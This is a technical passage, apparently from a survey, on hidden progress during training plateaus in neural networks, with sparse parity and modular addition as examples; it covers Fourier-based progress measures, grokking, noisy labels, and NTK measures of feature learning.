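In the other networks, the weights changed steadily in the right places throughout the plateau, which is the most direct evidence that these networks were not learning by random search. In a random search, noise from the sampled examples would move the weights until they happened to land on the right coordinates, which would also take a number of steps that grows like a power of n. But each step would be equally likely to succeed, so if the search took 10,000 steps on average, about 1 per cent of runs should succeed within the first 100. Barak and colleagues repeated training many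 times and found no such early successes. A network with ten times as many neurons should also search about ten times as fast, but widening the networks did not bring a proportional gain.

### How the gradient singles out the relevant coordinates

Consider one ReLU neuron with a weight of +1 on each of the 50 inputs and a constant of −7. It is active when the inputs sum to 8 or more, which happens on about 16 per cent of examples. Early in training the network's output is close to zero, so the gradient step changes weight i in proportion to the neuron's readout coefficient times the average of

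y x_i × (1 if the neuron is active, 0 if not)

For a relevant coordinate such as x₄, y x₄ equals x₁₇x₃₀, because x₄² = 1. For an irrelevant coordinate such as x₉, y x₉ is a product of four different inputs. The gradient therefore depends on how the neuron's on-off state correlates with a product of two inputs for a relevant coordinate and of four for an irrelevant one.

These averages are Fourier coefficients of the on-off state, with products of coordinates in place of sine waves. When x₁₇ and x₃₀ agree, they add 2 or −2 to the sum, which makes a large total more likely than when they cancel. The neuron is therefore active slightly more often when their product is +1. A product of four inputs is much more weakly related to the sum. In this example, the average is 0.0050 for each relevant coordinate and 0.0002 in size for each irrelevant one. Barak and colleagues call this difference the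 Fourier gap.

The gap is hard to detect in a single step because, with batches of 32 examples, the random error in each average is about 0.07, or 14 times the signal. But the signal pushes in the same direction at every step, while the errors partly cancel. After 2,000 steps, the accumulated push on a relevant weight is about three times the typical random drift.

The push also gets stronger as the relevant weights grow. For k = 3, the push on each relevant weight is roughly proportional to the product of the other two, so doubling all three weights makes the push four times as strong. The single neuron's overlap accelerated in the same way for an information exponent of 3. In this approximation, the relevant weights take half of the search time to double. The neuron's correlation with the label depends on the product of all three weights, so by then it has grown eightfold, but only from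 about 0.003 to 0.02. The network has made a lot of progress by this point, but its error is still close to 50 per cent.

Because the starting signs are random, the push enlarges the relevant weights in about half of the neurons and shrinks them in the rest. Barak and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network whose width does not depend on n can learn the task this way.

### What changes the length of the plateau

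The Fourier gap also explains why extra neurons can help. For k = 3, a neuron that sums only 10 of the 50 inputs has a signal about five times as strong as one that sums all 50, so detecting it takes about 1/25 as many examples. But the neuron helps with coordinate 4 only if its 10 inputs include both 17 and 30, which is true of about one random group in 27. A network can therefore learn from fewer examples if it has many neurons that sum different small groups of inputs.

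*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) gives nearly matching upper and lower bounds for this trade-off. For networks that start with non-negative weights, the number of examples multiplied by the effective width must be about n^(k−1), up to logarithmic factors. Effective width is the number of different responses in the hidden layer, so a thousand near-copies of one neuron count as one. The bounds concern whether the gradient carries detectable information about the hidden set, and real training may use that information less efficiently. The paper also shows that discovering a parity can require far more variety in the hidden layer than computing it afterwards, which takes a number of neurons that depends only on k.

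The optimiser and the dataset matter too. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) rescales the hidden layer's gradient so that all its singular directions advance at the same speed, much as Muon does. This shortened the plateau on sparse parity.

More data can also slow learning. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) used a denser version of the task, in which about half of the coordinates are relevant. One transformer learned worse than a transformer half its width, despite training for twice as many steps on 30 times as many different examples. Its training accuracy was also low, so the larger dataset had slowed the fitting itself. The effect shrank but did not disappear when Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data. Fully connected networks improved steadily with more data, but they also differed from the transformers in size and training settings.

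### Measuring progress with and without the answer

Barak and colleagues tracked the weights on the relevant coordinates, the Fourier gap, and the largest distance that any weight had moved from its starting value. All three changed during the plateau. These are progress measures, quantities that change steadily while the loss or error stays flat.

Calculating the first two measures requires knowing the hidden set. The third is a proxy that anyone can compute, but it is less sensitive. A layer with 1,000 neurons and 50 inputs has 50,000 weights, and the largest of 50,000 random movements is more than four times the typical one. In the example above, a relevant weight has moved only about three times the typical amount after 2,000 steps, so it would not yet stand out. A large movement also does not show that the weight moved for the right reason.

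*Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023) found another simple proxy, an early decrease in the overall size of the weights, which was associated with faster generalisation on sparse parity. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) studied training on a fixed set of 1,000 examples with n = 40 and k = 3. This setup produces grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but performs well on new data only much later. They linked the late improvement to rapid growth in the weights of a small group of neurons.

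*Two Speeds of Learning*, which also used n = 40 and k = 3, uses a more general measure called the critical dimension. This is roughly the smallest number of random directions that gives a linear classifier an even chance of separating the classes when the hidden activations are projected onto them. Computing it requires the labels but not knowledge of which coordinates are relevant. On sparse parity and two other grokking tasks, the critical dimension fell gradually. Between 5 and 50 per cent of its total fall on test inputs came before test accuracy began to rise, so at the lower end of that range there was little hidden progress to detect.

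*Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (Naidu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) objects that measures based on weights show that a network is becoming more similar to a solution, but not that it computes anything meaningful yet. They trained transformers on other algorithmic tasks and used linear probes to look for intermediate results, such as the carry bit in binary addition. The probes could read some of these results before the loss dropped. Deleting the carry bit from a network that had mastered 16-bit addition raised its loss from under a billionth to 0.03, while deleting a random direction had almost no effect. This establishes that the finished network used the carry bit, but not that it was already doing so during the plateau.

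*Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (2024) trained student networks on parity, with n = 100 and k = 6, using a much wider teacher network. Students that imitated a series of the teacher's checkpoints learned faster than students that imitated only the finished teacher, because a partly trained teacher's outputs correlate with individual relevant coordinates, whereas the true labels do not. The teacher's outputs therefore reflect partial progress, in a form another network can use, before the teacher has mastered the task.

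Some flat curves have a simpler cause, which is that the score counts only fully correct answers. *Replica Fragmentation and Glassy Dynamics in Parity Learning* (2026) scored transformers on getting all 12 bits of an answer right. If each bit is right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole answer is right only 28 per cent of the time, so the score hides earlier gains. Scoring single bits would not remove the plateau in sparse parity, where the answer is already a single bit.

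### Predicting when the error will fall

In the approximation above for k = 3, the reciprocal of the relevant weights falls in a straight line and reaches zero when the search ends. Someone who knew the hidden set could in principle extend that line to estimate when the error would drop. A useful forecast would have to work without that knowledge, and later tests suggest this is hard.

Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, adapted the measures of Barak and colleagues to a related task. The input is a pair of whole numbers, and the label indicates whether one is even and the other odd. In four runs, the total distance the weights had moved levelled off early in training, while the share of hidden activity that matched the correct rule stayed near zero until about when the test loss fell. Neither measure gave much warning of that fall.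 This shows that such measures may not carry over even to a similar task, though it is not a direct test of the original proxy, because Lin and Wang measured the movement of all the weights together instead of the largest single movement.

They did find an earlier sign of change by raising or lowering the weight decay for 500 epochs (passes through the training data), restoring it, and recording how much sooner or later the network generalised. Early in the plateau, the size of the change in weight decay had no consistent effect on when the network generalised. From about 4,000 epochs before test accuracy reached 90 per cent, stronger weight decay reliably brought generalisation forward. Sparse parity showed a similar shift, in 24 runs selected from 508 for having a clean plateau and transition. But each measurement requires training the altered network until it generalises, so the method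 can detect the hidden change only after the fact.

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) argues that a forecast should be judged on how early it comes and how often it raises a false alarm, as well as on its accuracy. Howe trained 30 small language models that learned to copy repeated sequences. A threshold on the training loss predicted the order in which the runs acquired this ability as accurately as an internal precursor did, but its median warning was 50 steps, compared with 975 for the precursor. The precursor raised a false alarm in all 10 runs on a second artificial language, where it was useful for another purpose and copying could not develop. The largest weight movement in a parity network could raise false alarms too, since weights also move when a network memorises.

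It may be easier to predict whether a network will learn the task at all. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) calculates which combinations of dataset size and training noise lead to success on sparse parity. A version of the theory with an adjustable strength for each input coordinate closely matched the boundary between success and failure in trained networks, including a region where moderate noise reduced the amount of data needed. The theory does not predict when the error will drop during a run.

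### The same transition without gradient descent

Recursive feature machines provide another test of the random-search explanation. They alternate between kernel regression and updating how the distance between inputs is measured. Each round solves its regression exactly, so the algorithm has no noisy weight updates that could find the answer by chance.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues ran five rounds with 50 input coordinates, using either the AGOP or their FACT matrix as the update rule. They used 500 training examples for k = 2, 5,000 for k = 3 and 50,000 for k = 4. Both versions learned the task in all three cases, and their final feature matrices were concentrated on the relevant coordinates. With k = 4 and only 25,000 examples, the FACT version improved suddenly after a delay, much as neural networks do. Repeatedly amplifying the coordinates that the current predictor depends on can therefore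 produce a sudden transition without a neural network or random exploration.

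## Modular addition: frequencies in the weights before and without generalisation

The target feature in modular addition is a set of frequencies, each involving every input coordinate, whereas in sparse parity it is a small set of input coordinates. Networks trained on modular addition often answer all their training examples correctly while failing on nearly all new ones, sometimes for thousands of steps. During that time, researchers can check whether the right frequencies are already in the weights.

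The task is to add two whole numbers a and b, each between 0 and p − 1, and give the remainder after dividing by p, which is usually a prime. With p = 5, the answer for 3 and 4 is 2. The network receives each number as a list of p entries with a single 1 marking its position, so nothing in the input indicates that 3 comes between 2 and 4. It has one output for each possible answer and picks the answer with the largest output. There are only p² pairs, so experimenters can train on some of them and test on all the others.

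In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues first reported grokking, a long delay between fitting the training data and generalising, in small transformers trained on tasks such as modular addition.

### How waves compute a remainder

Suppose the numbers 0 to 4 are evenly spaced around a circle, 72 degrees apart, so that 3 is at 216 degrees and 4 is at 288 degrees. Their angles add up to 504 degrees, which is the same position as 144 degrees, where 2 is. Each candidate answer c can then be scored by the cosine of the angle between c and the sum. This is frequency 1. At frequency 2, the numbers are twice as far apart, at 144 degrees, and the same calculation gives a second set of scores.

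| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at frequency 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Score at frequency 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The correct answer scores 1 at every frequency, while the wrong answers' scores partly cancel when added across frequencies. Using several frequencies helps when p is large. With p = 113 and only one frequency, the closest wrong answers score 0.998, so a little noise could change the network's output.

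A network can carry out this calculation if its weights form waves. Let θ = 2πk/p for frequency k, and consider a hidden unit that squares its input. If its weights for a and b are cos A and cos B, where A = θa + φ_a and B = θb + φ_b, it computes

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½cos 2A + ½cos 2B + cos(A − B) + cos(A + B)

Only the last term depends on a + b alone. If the unit's output weight for answer c is cos(θc + φ_out), with φ_out = φ_a + φ_b, that term contributes ½cos(θ(a + b − c)), which is half the score in the table. The other contributions contain the phases φ_a and φ_b, so they tend to cancel when summed over many units with different phases. Andrey Gromov published an explicit solution of this kind in 2023. Researchers can therefore check for the target feature by looking for matching frequencies in a neuron's three sets of weights and for the phase relation φ_out = φ_a + φ_b.

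### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer performs modular addition after training on 30 per cent of the input pairs for p = 113. The network soon fitted the training pairs perfectly, but its test accuracy approached 100 per cent only after about 10,000 epochs. By then it relied on five of the 56 distinct frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Deleting any one of them from its outputs raised the loss substantially, while deleting everything else lowered it by 70 per cent.

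Nanda and colleagues turned these deletions into two progress measures and applied them to earlier checkpoints. The restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies are kept in the outputs, and it falls if a solution based on those frequencies is forming. The excluded loss is the loss on the training data when only those five frequencies are removed. A memorised solution spreads over many frequencies, so removing five should affect it little. A rising excluded loss therefore indicates that the network is relying more on the five frequencies for its training answers too.

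| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | high and flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The network thus built most of its general solution during the 8,000 epochs in which neither the training loss nor the test loss moved. The test loss stayed high because the memorised solution was still active and acts as noise on new inputs, as Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) explain in *A Toy Model of Universality*. Weight decay removed the memorised solution during cleanup. Networks in this setup did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation.

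Both measures can be computed only after training, because they use the five frequencies found in the finished network. Barez and colleagues describe this as typical of progress measures. Nanda and colleagues also say they have no criterion for predicting when the test loss will drop.

### The inverse participation ratio

The inverse participation ratio (IPR) does not require knowing which frequencies the finished network will use. It measures how far a neuron's weights concentrate on a few frequencies, whichever they are. If ŵ₁, ŵ₂, … are the Fourier components of the neuron's weights for a, then

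IPR = (|ŵ₁|⁴ + |ŵ₂|⁴ + …) / (|ŵ₁|² + |ŵ₂|² + …)²

If n components have equal size and the rest are zero, the IPR is 1/n. A wave of one frequency usually has both a sine and a cosine component, so a neuron tuned to a single frequency has an IPR of around 1/2. Random weights have an IPR of 0.02 or 0.03 when p = 113.

Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, used the IPR to test whether grokking leads to different features from ordinary training. They trained fully connected ReLU networks on 70 per cent of the pairs for p = 113, changing only the size of the starting weights. Large starting weights produced grokking, while small ones produced steady learning, in which test accuracy followed training accuracy without a long delay. The mean final IPR was 0.43 for the grokked networks and 0.53 for the steadily trained ones. Both are close to the single-frequency value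 and far above chance, so both kinds of training produced the same type of feature. In the grokking runs, the IPR rose throughout the plateau.

A network can learn the task and still have a low IPR. Manning-Coe and colleagues used stronger weight decay and small starting weights to train networks that lost only 5 per cent of their accuracy when 95 per cent of their weights were set to zero. These networks had a mean IPR nearly ten times lower, and their wave structure was breaking down, but they still did the addition.

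Not every grokking plateau hides this kind of progress. In a second task, networks classified pictures of a grid of magnetic spins as ordered or disordered, and the relevant feature was the grid's energy. The correlation between the hidden units and the energy stayed roughly constant during the plateau and improved only when the network began to generalise. Most of the change in the weights during the plateau was shrinkage.

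### Circulant feature matrices

Recursive feature machines also grok modular addition. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) trained them with modulus p = 61 in *Emergence in non-neural models*. The training loss was zero at every iteration. Test loss and test accuracy did not change for the first eight iterations, and then accuracy rose sharply to 100 per cent.

The feature matrix M has a row and a column for each possible value of a and of b. In the block that links values of a to values of b, the final entries were nearly constant along diagonals that wrap around the edges, as in a block with rows (5, 1, 3), (3, 5, 1) and (1, 3, 5). Such a block is called circulant. Its eigenvectors are the Fourier waves, so it scales each frequency by its own factor without mixing frequencies. Subspace alignment would work poorly here because, as Mallinar and colleagues note, the useful features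 are not confined to a few input directions.

They used two measures instead. Circulant deviation is the total squared difference between each entry and the average of its diagonal, divided by the total of the squared entries. It is 0 for a circulant block and close to 1 for one with random entries averaging zero. AGOP alignment is the cosine similarity between the current AGOP and the one at the end of training. Both improved almost linearly over the iterations when the test loss was flat. In neural networks trained on the same task, both improved for 5 to 10 epochs before the test loss changed.

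AGOP alignment can be computed for any task, but it reaches 1 at the end of every run by definition, even if the final model never generalises. Circulant deviation has a fixed target, but choosing that target requires knowing the task. For modular multiplication, the circulant pattern appears only after reordering the numbers by their discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition.

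Mallinar and colleagues also tested whether circulant structure is enough for generalisation. They transformed the inputs with a random circulant matrix and trained an ordinary kernel machine on them. This machine generalised better than the recursive feature machine did after learning its own features. Neural networks trained on 17.5 per cent of the pairs reached 100 per cent test accuracy within several hundred epochs with transformed inputs, but had not reached it after 3,000 epochs without the transformation. This is stronger evidence than the timing of the two measures, because the experimenters supplied the structure and generalisation followed.

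### A nearly flat loss at a positive level

In the experiments above, the training loss was close to zero by the time the features improved. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, studied a plateau at a much higher loss. They used cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer, so the loss can be high even when the network chooses correctly, if its confidence is low. With p = 31, for instance, it might give the correct answer a probability of 0.23 and spread the rest over the 30 wrong answers, which would make the loss on that example about 1.5.

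The networks had one hidden layer of 512 ReLU units and were trained on 768 of the 961 pairs. The hidden weights were updated in Muon-style steps of fixed length, the kind that caused some of the flat losses in the teacher–student experiments above. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan chose the settings and the measurement window (updates 4,500 to 12,000) after preliminary runs, then trained 20 new networks.

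| Measurement in the 20 new runs | Result |
|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 100% at every update in the window |
| Variation in training loss within the window | 6.3 to 7.8% |
| Fourier fraction, start to end of window | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| Held-out accuracy, start to end of window | 0% to between 92 and 98% |
| Refit reaches 90% held-out accuracy | update 6,500 |
| Network reaches 90% held-out accuracy | updates 9,631 to 11,665 |

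The refit used only the training pairs and a penalty on large coefficients. It reached 90 per cent accuracy more than 3,000 updates before the network did, so the hidden features could support mostly correct answers well before the network's own readout produced them. But the penalty stayed fixed while the hidden weights shrank, so the refit cannot separate changes in the features' direction from changes in their size.

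The loss was only approximately flat, falling by 1.5 to 3.4 per cent while the networks' own accuracy rose from 10 to 90 per cent. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan therefore ran a preregistered test with p = 23, which required 18 of 20 runs to reach 90 per cent accuracy with almost no fall in the loss, but only 10 did. In a second test, with a target of 50 per cent accuracy, all 20 runs passed. The effect also depends on the training settings. With an earlier set, most runs had a flat loss at only one of six primes.

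In a one-block transformer trained with p = 113, the refit instead lagged behind the network, because it gave equal weight to all 56 frequencies although the features contained only 7 to 13 of them. When restricted to the eight strongest frequencies in the training data, the refit led the network in all 10 runs. Restricting the network's own outputs to the same eight frequencies gave about the same lead. The network's readout was therefore already adequate, and memorised terms at other frequencies were hiding the correct answers, much as in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied.

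### What a Fourier fraction of 0.12 means

The Fourier fraction measures how much of the variation in the hidden units depends only on a + b mod p. To compute it, researchers subtract each unit's mean over all p² pairs (a, b) from its values, then replace each centred value with the average over all pairs that have the same a + b mod p. The Fourier fraction is the sum of squares of these averaged values, across all pairs and units, divided by the same sum for the centred values. It is 1 if every hidden unit depends only on a + b mod p.

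A rise from 0.02 to 0.12 might suggest that the networks had learned only 12 per cent of the rule. But even an ideal network can score far below 1. For units that square their inputs, an earlier proof by Depen Morwani and colleagues identifies the maximum-margin network, the one in which the correct answer leads the best wrong answer by as much as possible for a given size of weights. Each of its neurons uses a single frequency, so it computes the expression given earlier:

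1 + ½cos 2A + ½cos 2B + cos(A − B) + cos(A + B)

Centring removes the constant. The squares of the remaining coefficients are ¼, ¼, 1 and 1, which sum to 2.5, and only the last term depends on a + b. The Fourier fraction is therefore 1/2.5, or 2/5, even though the network answers every question correctly.

The 20 networks used ReLU units, for which the same calculation gives a lower fraction, about 0.11 if each unit computes the ReLU of cos A + cos B. A score of 0.12 is therefore roughly what a finished network of single-frequency ReLU units would have, which fits the networks' accuracy of 92 to 98 per cent.

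Kumar and Sankaranarayanan give 1/(p + 1), or 0.031 for p = 31, as the expected score of a random direction in the space of all possible hidden features. An untrained ReLU network would score much less, about 0.005, because most of the variation in its units depends on a alone or b alone. The score of 0.02 at the start of the window is therefore below the expected score of a random direction but already about four times that of an untrained network.

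The fraction can rise either because the part that depends on a + b grows or because the total variation shrinks. In these runs, that part grew by only 22 to 31 per cent during the window, while the total variation fell to about a fifth of its starting value, so most of the rise came from the network losing other structure. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also proved that, for specially constructed starting weights and large primes, a refit can be accurate while the Fourier fraction is still close to zero.

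### Training on partly wrong labels

Wrong labels make it easier to separate memorising from learning the rule, because a network can fit them only by memorising. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) replaced 35 per cent of the training labels with random ones, then trained networks with 500 hidden units and a squared activation on half of the pairs for p = 97. The outcome depended on the strength of weight decay.

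| Weight decay | Accuracy on the training labels | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | near 100% | near 100% |
| 5 | between 65% and 100% | near 100% |
| 15 | about 65% | 100% |
| 20 | falls to chance | reaches 100%, then falls to chance |

Without weight decay, the networks learned the rule and also memorised the wrong labels. At a weight decay of 15, they gave the true answers even for the mislabelled training pairs, so their test accuracy was higher than their training accuracy.

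The IPR helped explain how one network could both generalise and reproduce wrong labels. Without weight decay, its neurons fell into a high-IPR group and a low-IPR group. Doshi and colleagues removed neurons one at a time, starting with the lowest IPR. Accuracy on the wrong labels fell, while test accuracy stayed high. When they started with the highest IPR instead, test accuracy fell and the network continued to reproduce the wrong labels. These removals show that the two groups affect the output differently, which the IPR values alone could not establish.

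In another experiment, batch normalisation, a standard technique that rescales each unit's values, also made networks ignore wrong labels. It left the distribution of IPRs almost unchanged but gave low-IPR neurons much smaller scaling factors. Networks with similar IPRs can therefore respond differently to the same wrong labels.

The two groups do not always separate this cleanly. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, also trained networks on modular arithmetic with wrong labels. Splitting up the network could improve generalisation, but memorisation and generalisation remained mixed within individual neurons, and existing tools could not fully separate them.

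### Rebuilding a network from its frequencies and phases

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) looked for the same structure in networks that never generalised. The networks had 256 ReLU units and were trained on 30 per cent of the pairs for p = 97. With 30 per cent of the training labels wrong, final accuracy on new pairs was 0.40 per cent, below the 1.03 per cent expected from guessing.

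The difference from Doshi and colleagues' result probably comes partly from the amount of correct data. Swaroop trained networks on about 2,000 correctly labelled pairs, while Doshi and colleagues used about 3,100. The two experiments also used different activation functions, widths and losses.

Swaroop then built a new network from each trained one, replacing every neuron as follows:

1. Take the Fourier transform of the neuron's weights for a, and record the frequency and phase of the largest component.
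2. Record the phase of the largest component in its weights for b, and likewise in its output weights.
3. Replace both sets of input weights with square waves, which switch between +1 and −1, and the output weights with a cosine wave. All three waves use the frequency from step 1 and their own recorded phases.
4. Set all constant terms to zero.

Swaroop tested the rebuilt network without further training, on the same new pairs as the original, using checkpoints from two points in training.

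| Wrong labels | Checkpoint | Original network | Rebuilt network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | first reaches 99% training accuracy | 0.00% | 85.2% |
| None | end of training | 99.98% | 99.9% |
| 30% | first reaches 99% training accuracy | 0.10% | 67.6% |
| 30% | end of training | 0.40% | 95.8% |

#### Does the procedure supply the answer itself?

The rebuilding procedure supplies much of the solution it is meant to find. It imposes clean waves, a shared frequency within each neuron and equal amplitudes, all of which help with modular addition. But it does not impose the phase relation φ_out = φ_a + φ_b, which would have made it work on any network. Swaroop also built networks from scratch with randomly chosen phases that satisfied this relation, and with 256 neurons they scored 98.5 per cent without any training.

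The procedure takes all three phases from the trained weights. When Swaroop applied it to random weights as a control, the rebuilt networks had an accuracy of about 1/97, the same as guessing. Random weights have unrelated phases, so the neurons' contributions to the correct answer cancel. The trained weights must therefore have satisfied the phase relation, at least approximately. Swaroop also checked this directly, and the relation held almost exactly for the neurons with the most strongly periodic weights at every noise level tested.

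Even with the control, the rebuilt network's accuracy does not measure how complete the original solution was, because adding up 256 cleaned-up neurons can produce high accuracy from an imperfect phase relation. A comparison with the networks built from scratch gives a rough estimate of the phase errors. A network built from scratch with about 100 neurons would score 67.6 per cent. Because the signal grows in proportion to the number of neurons and the noise in proportion to its square root, 256 neurons would reach the same score if the average cosine of their phase errors were about 0.6. For a score of 95.8 per cent, the average would be about 0.9.

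A stricter control would use networks trained on entirely random labels, because training changes their weights but gives them no rule to learn. Swaroop's noise levels stop at 30 per cent, so most labels always followed the rule.

Swaroop also tried keeping the learned amplitudes and constant terms. For networks at the end of training, this made little difference to the rebuilt version's accuracy. The rest of their weights, outside each neuron's dominant waves, must therefore have been the main obstacle to generalising. At the earlier checkpoints, it lowered accuracy to between 37 and 63 per cent, so the amplitudes and constants had not yet settled either.

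The rebuilt networks thus show that the target feature is present in the weights, although the original network's accuracy of 0.40 per cent shows that it does not use the feature successfully. A failed rebuild does not show that the feature is absent. Networks with hyperbolic tangent units reached 99.6 per cent accuracy on new pairs, but their rebuilt versions scored only 0.8 per cent. Their phases matched either φ_a + φ_b or that value plus half a turn, and the procedure did not allow for the second case.

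### Are Fourier waves the right features to look for?

All these measures except AGOP alignment assume that the network represents numbers as waves or in terms of the sum a + b. They could give low scores to a network that had learned the task well using some other pattern.

Swaroop's networks are a mild example. Their input weights were close to square waves, with intermediate values only near the points where the sign changed. A square wave is a sum of cosines at 1, 3, 5, … times its basic frequency, with amplitudes proportional to 1, 1/3, 1/5, …. A perfect square wave therefore has an IPR of about 1/3, compared with 1/2 for a cosine whose strength splits evenly between two components. But square waves work slightly better with ReLU units. Among the networks built from scratch with 64 neurons, those with square input waves scored 44 per cent and those with cosines 37 per cent. Changing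 from cosines to square waves would thus improve the solution but lower its IPR.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, address the broader objection by deriving the waves from the training data. If p = 5 and a = 1, the task shifts each value of b by one place, with 4 going to 0. If a = 2, it shifts each value by two places. Shifting a wave changes its phase but not its frequency, so the Fourier waves are the patterns that all these shifts preserve. Wang and colleagues show that when the weights are small, the main part of the gradient depends on the data through exactly these shifts, so each frequency in a neuron grows almost independently of the others.

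Each neuron has three amplitudes at each frequency, one for a, one for b and one for the output. In simplified equations for training, each amplitude grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other two, while weight decay shrinks all three. The frequency with the most favourable starting values outgrows the others, and its phases move towards φ_out = φ_a + φ_b. If no frequency grows fast enough to overcome weight decay, all the neuron's amplitudes shrink towards zero. In a small test with p = 7 and 50 neurons, about half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the equations correctly predicted that frequency for 93 per cent of them.

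The method also predicts when Fourier waves are the wrong patterns to look for. Wang and colleagues applied it to the bitwise exclusive-or of two numbers from 0 to 63. This task preserves the Hadamard patterns, which are particular sequences of +1 and −1. In a network trained on the task, neurons came to concentrate on individual Hadamard patterns, as predicted.

The analysis also addresses why, as Liu and Lu observed, the loss early in training often falls faster on wrongly labelled examples than on correctly labelled ones. Two correctly labelled examples with the same a always have different answers, but randomly labelled ones sometimes share an answer. The network can then reduce its loss on both examples by linking that value of a to that answer. Fitting some examples quickly is therefore not evidence that they follow a rule.

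The derivation applies only while the weights are small, and it relies on the curvature of the activation function at zero. The hyperbolic tangent (tanh) has no curvature there, and tanh networks generalised poorly in Wang and colleagues' experiments. However, Swaroop's tanh networks generalised almost perfectly, with the altered phase relation described above, so networks can apparently reach a frequency-based solution in a way that this theory does not cover.

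## True and shuffled labels: how much features change and how useful they are

Networks trained on partly wrong modular sums still had a rule to learn. Shuffling all the labels removes the rule by pairing inputs and labels at random, while keeping the inputs and the frequency of each label the same. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports that standard image classifiers can fit randomly labelled photographs perfectly but do no better than chance on test data.

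Göring and colleagues tested measures of feature learning by training the same network once on true labels and once on shuffled ones, then checking whether each measure differed between the two. If a measure has the same value for a network that predicts almost perfectly and one that predicts at chance, it can't be measuring how useful the features are.

### The feature learning gap

Judging how useful the learned features are requires a baseline, and Göring and colleagues use the network's own NTK before training. Kernel regression with that NTK approximates what the network could do without changing its features. For a training set of m examples, the feature learning gap is

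gap(m) = test error of the NTK predictor − test error of the network

If the kernel's error is 0.80 and the network's is 0.30, the gap is 0.50. The gap measures how much learning features helps, not how well the network performs. A network with an error of 0.05 has a gap of only 0.01 if its NTK has an error of 0.06. The gap can be negative. *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* describes cases, including standard image datasets, where feature learning does worse than lazy training because it produces too sparse a representation for a target that varies smoothly.

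Göring and colleagues measured the gap on CIFAR-10 and on a staircase function. The staircase function has 30 inputs, each +1 or −1, and its value is a sum of eight products:

y = z₇ + z₁ + z₂z₇ + z₃z₇ + z₀z₂z₇ + z₀z₄ + z₄z₅z₇ + z₀z₁z₂z₃z₄z₆z₇

In this order, each product contains exactly one coordinate that the earlier ones lack, so a network can learn the function one step at a time. The coordinate z₇ correlates with the label on its own, so the weights on it can grow first. A neuron that depends on z₇ then receives a signal about z₂, and so on up to the last product. If that seven-way product were the whole target, this would be a sparse parity task with no intermediate steps.

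The initial NTK can't use the steps because it treats all coordinates alike. It doesn't favor the correct seven-way product over the roughly two million others possible with 30 coordinates. According to Göring, Nam and colleagues, in *How feature learning breaks the curse of dimensionality in isotropic data*, the kernel needs about d^k examples for sparse targets such as a product of k of the d input coordinates. They attribute the network's advantage to weights that grow only along the relevant coordinates.

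On the staircase function, the network began to outperform the kernel at about 1,000 examples, and with more examples its error was orders of magnitude lower. Once the network was wide enough, making it wider did not change this threshold. On CIFAR-10, the network and its NTK had similar errors up to about 10,000 photographs. The initial kernel of a convolutional network favours smooth, local patterns, which suit photographs.

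### Change in the NTK

To measure how far the NTK has moved, researchers commonly use centred kernel alignment (CKA). It centres the NTK's tables of similarities from before and after training, so that every row and column averages zero, and then takes the cosine similarity between them:

CKA(A, B) = (A·B) / (|A| |B|)

Göring and colleagues define the change in the neural tangent kernel (NTK) as 1 minus the centered kernel alignment (CKA) of the initial and final NTKs. For kernels, CKA lies between 0 and 1, and multiplying either kernel matrix by a positive constant doesn't affect it.

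The size of the NTK change may have little to do with how useful the change is. Suppose a network sees four objects: a red ball, a red cube, a blue ball and a blue cube. Its initial similarity between two objects is the sum of a colour part, which is +1 if their colours match and −1 if they differ, and a shape part defined the same way. If training removes the shape part and keeps the colour part, the CKA is 0.71 and the NTK change is 0.29. If training removes the colour part and keeps the shape part, the change is also 0.29. When the correct answer depends on colour, only the network that kept the colour part has learned the right feature.

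On CIFAR-10, the NTK change did not distinguish true labels from shuffled ones. This is only limited evidence against using it to measure the feature learning gap. Up to about 10,000 photographs, the gap was close to zero for true labels, and it should also be close to zero for shuffled labels, which neither the network nor the kernel can predict. Even a perfect measure of the gap would not separate the two cases over that range.

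The staircase function is a better test because the gap is large there. Starting at about 3,000 examples, the NTK change rose for true labels but not for shuffled ones, which suggested that the measure was detecting useful features. Göring and colleagues then multiplied the network's output by 100. A larger output scale usually means lazier training, and *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting* (Yeom, Ha and Lee, 2026) defines feature-learning strength as the inverse of that scale. After the rescaling, the difference between true and shuffled labels disappeared, but the test error barely changed. The difference had therefore depended on the output scale and not only on what the network had learned.

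The paper's account of this result is not entirely clear, because one sentence also describes the learning curves for true and shuffled labels as indistinguishable after the rescaling. Those curves can't be of test error if the network trained on true labels still predicted well.

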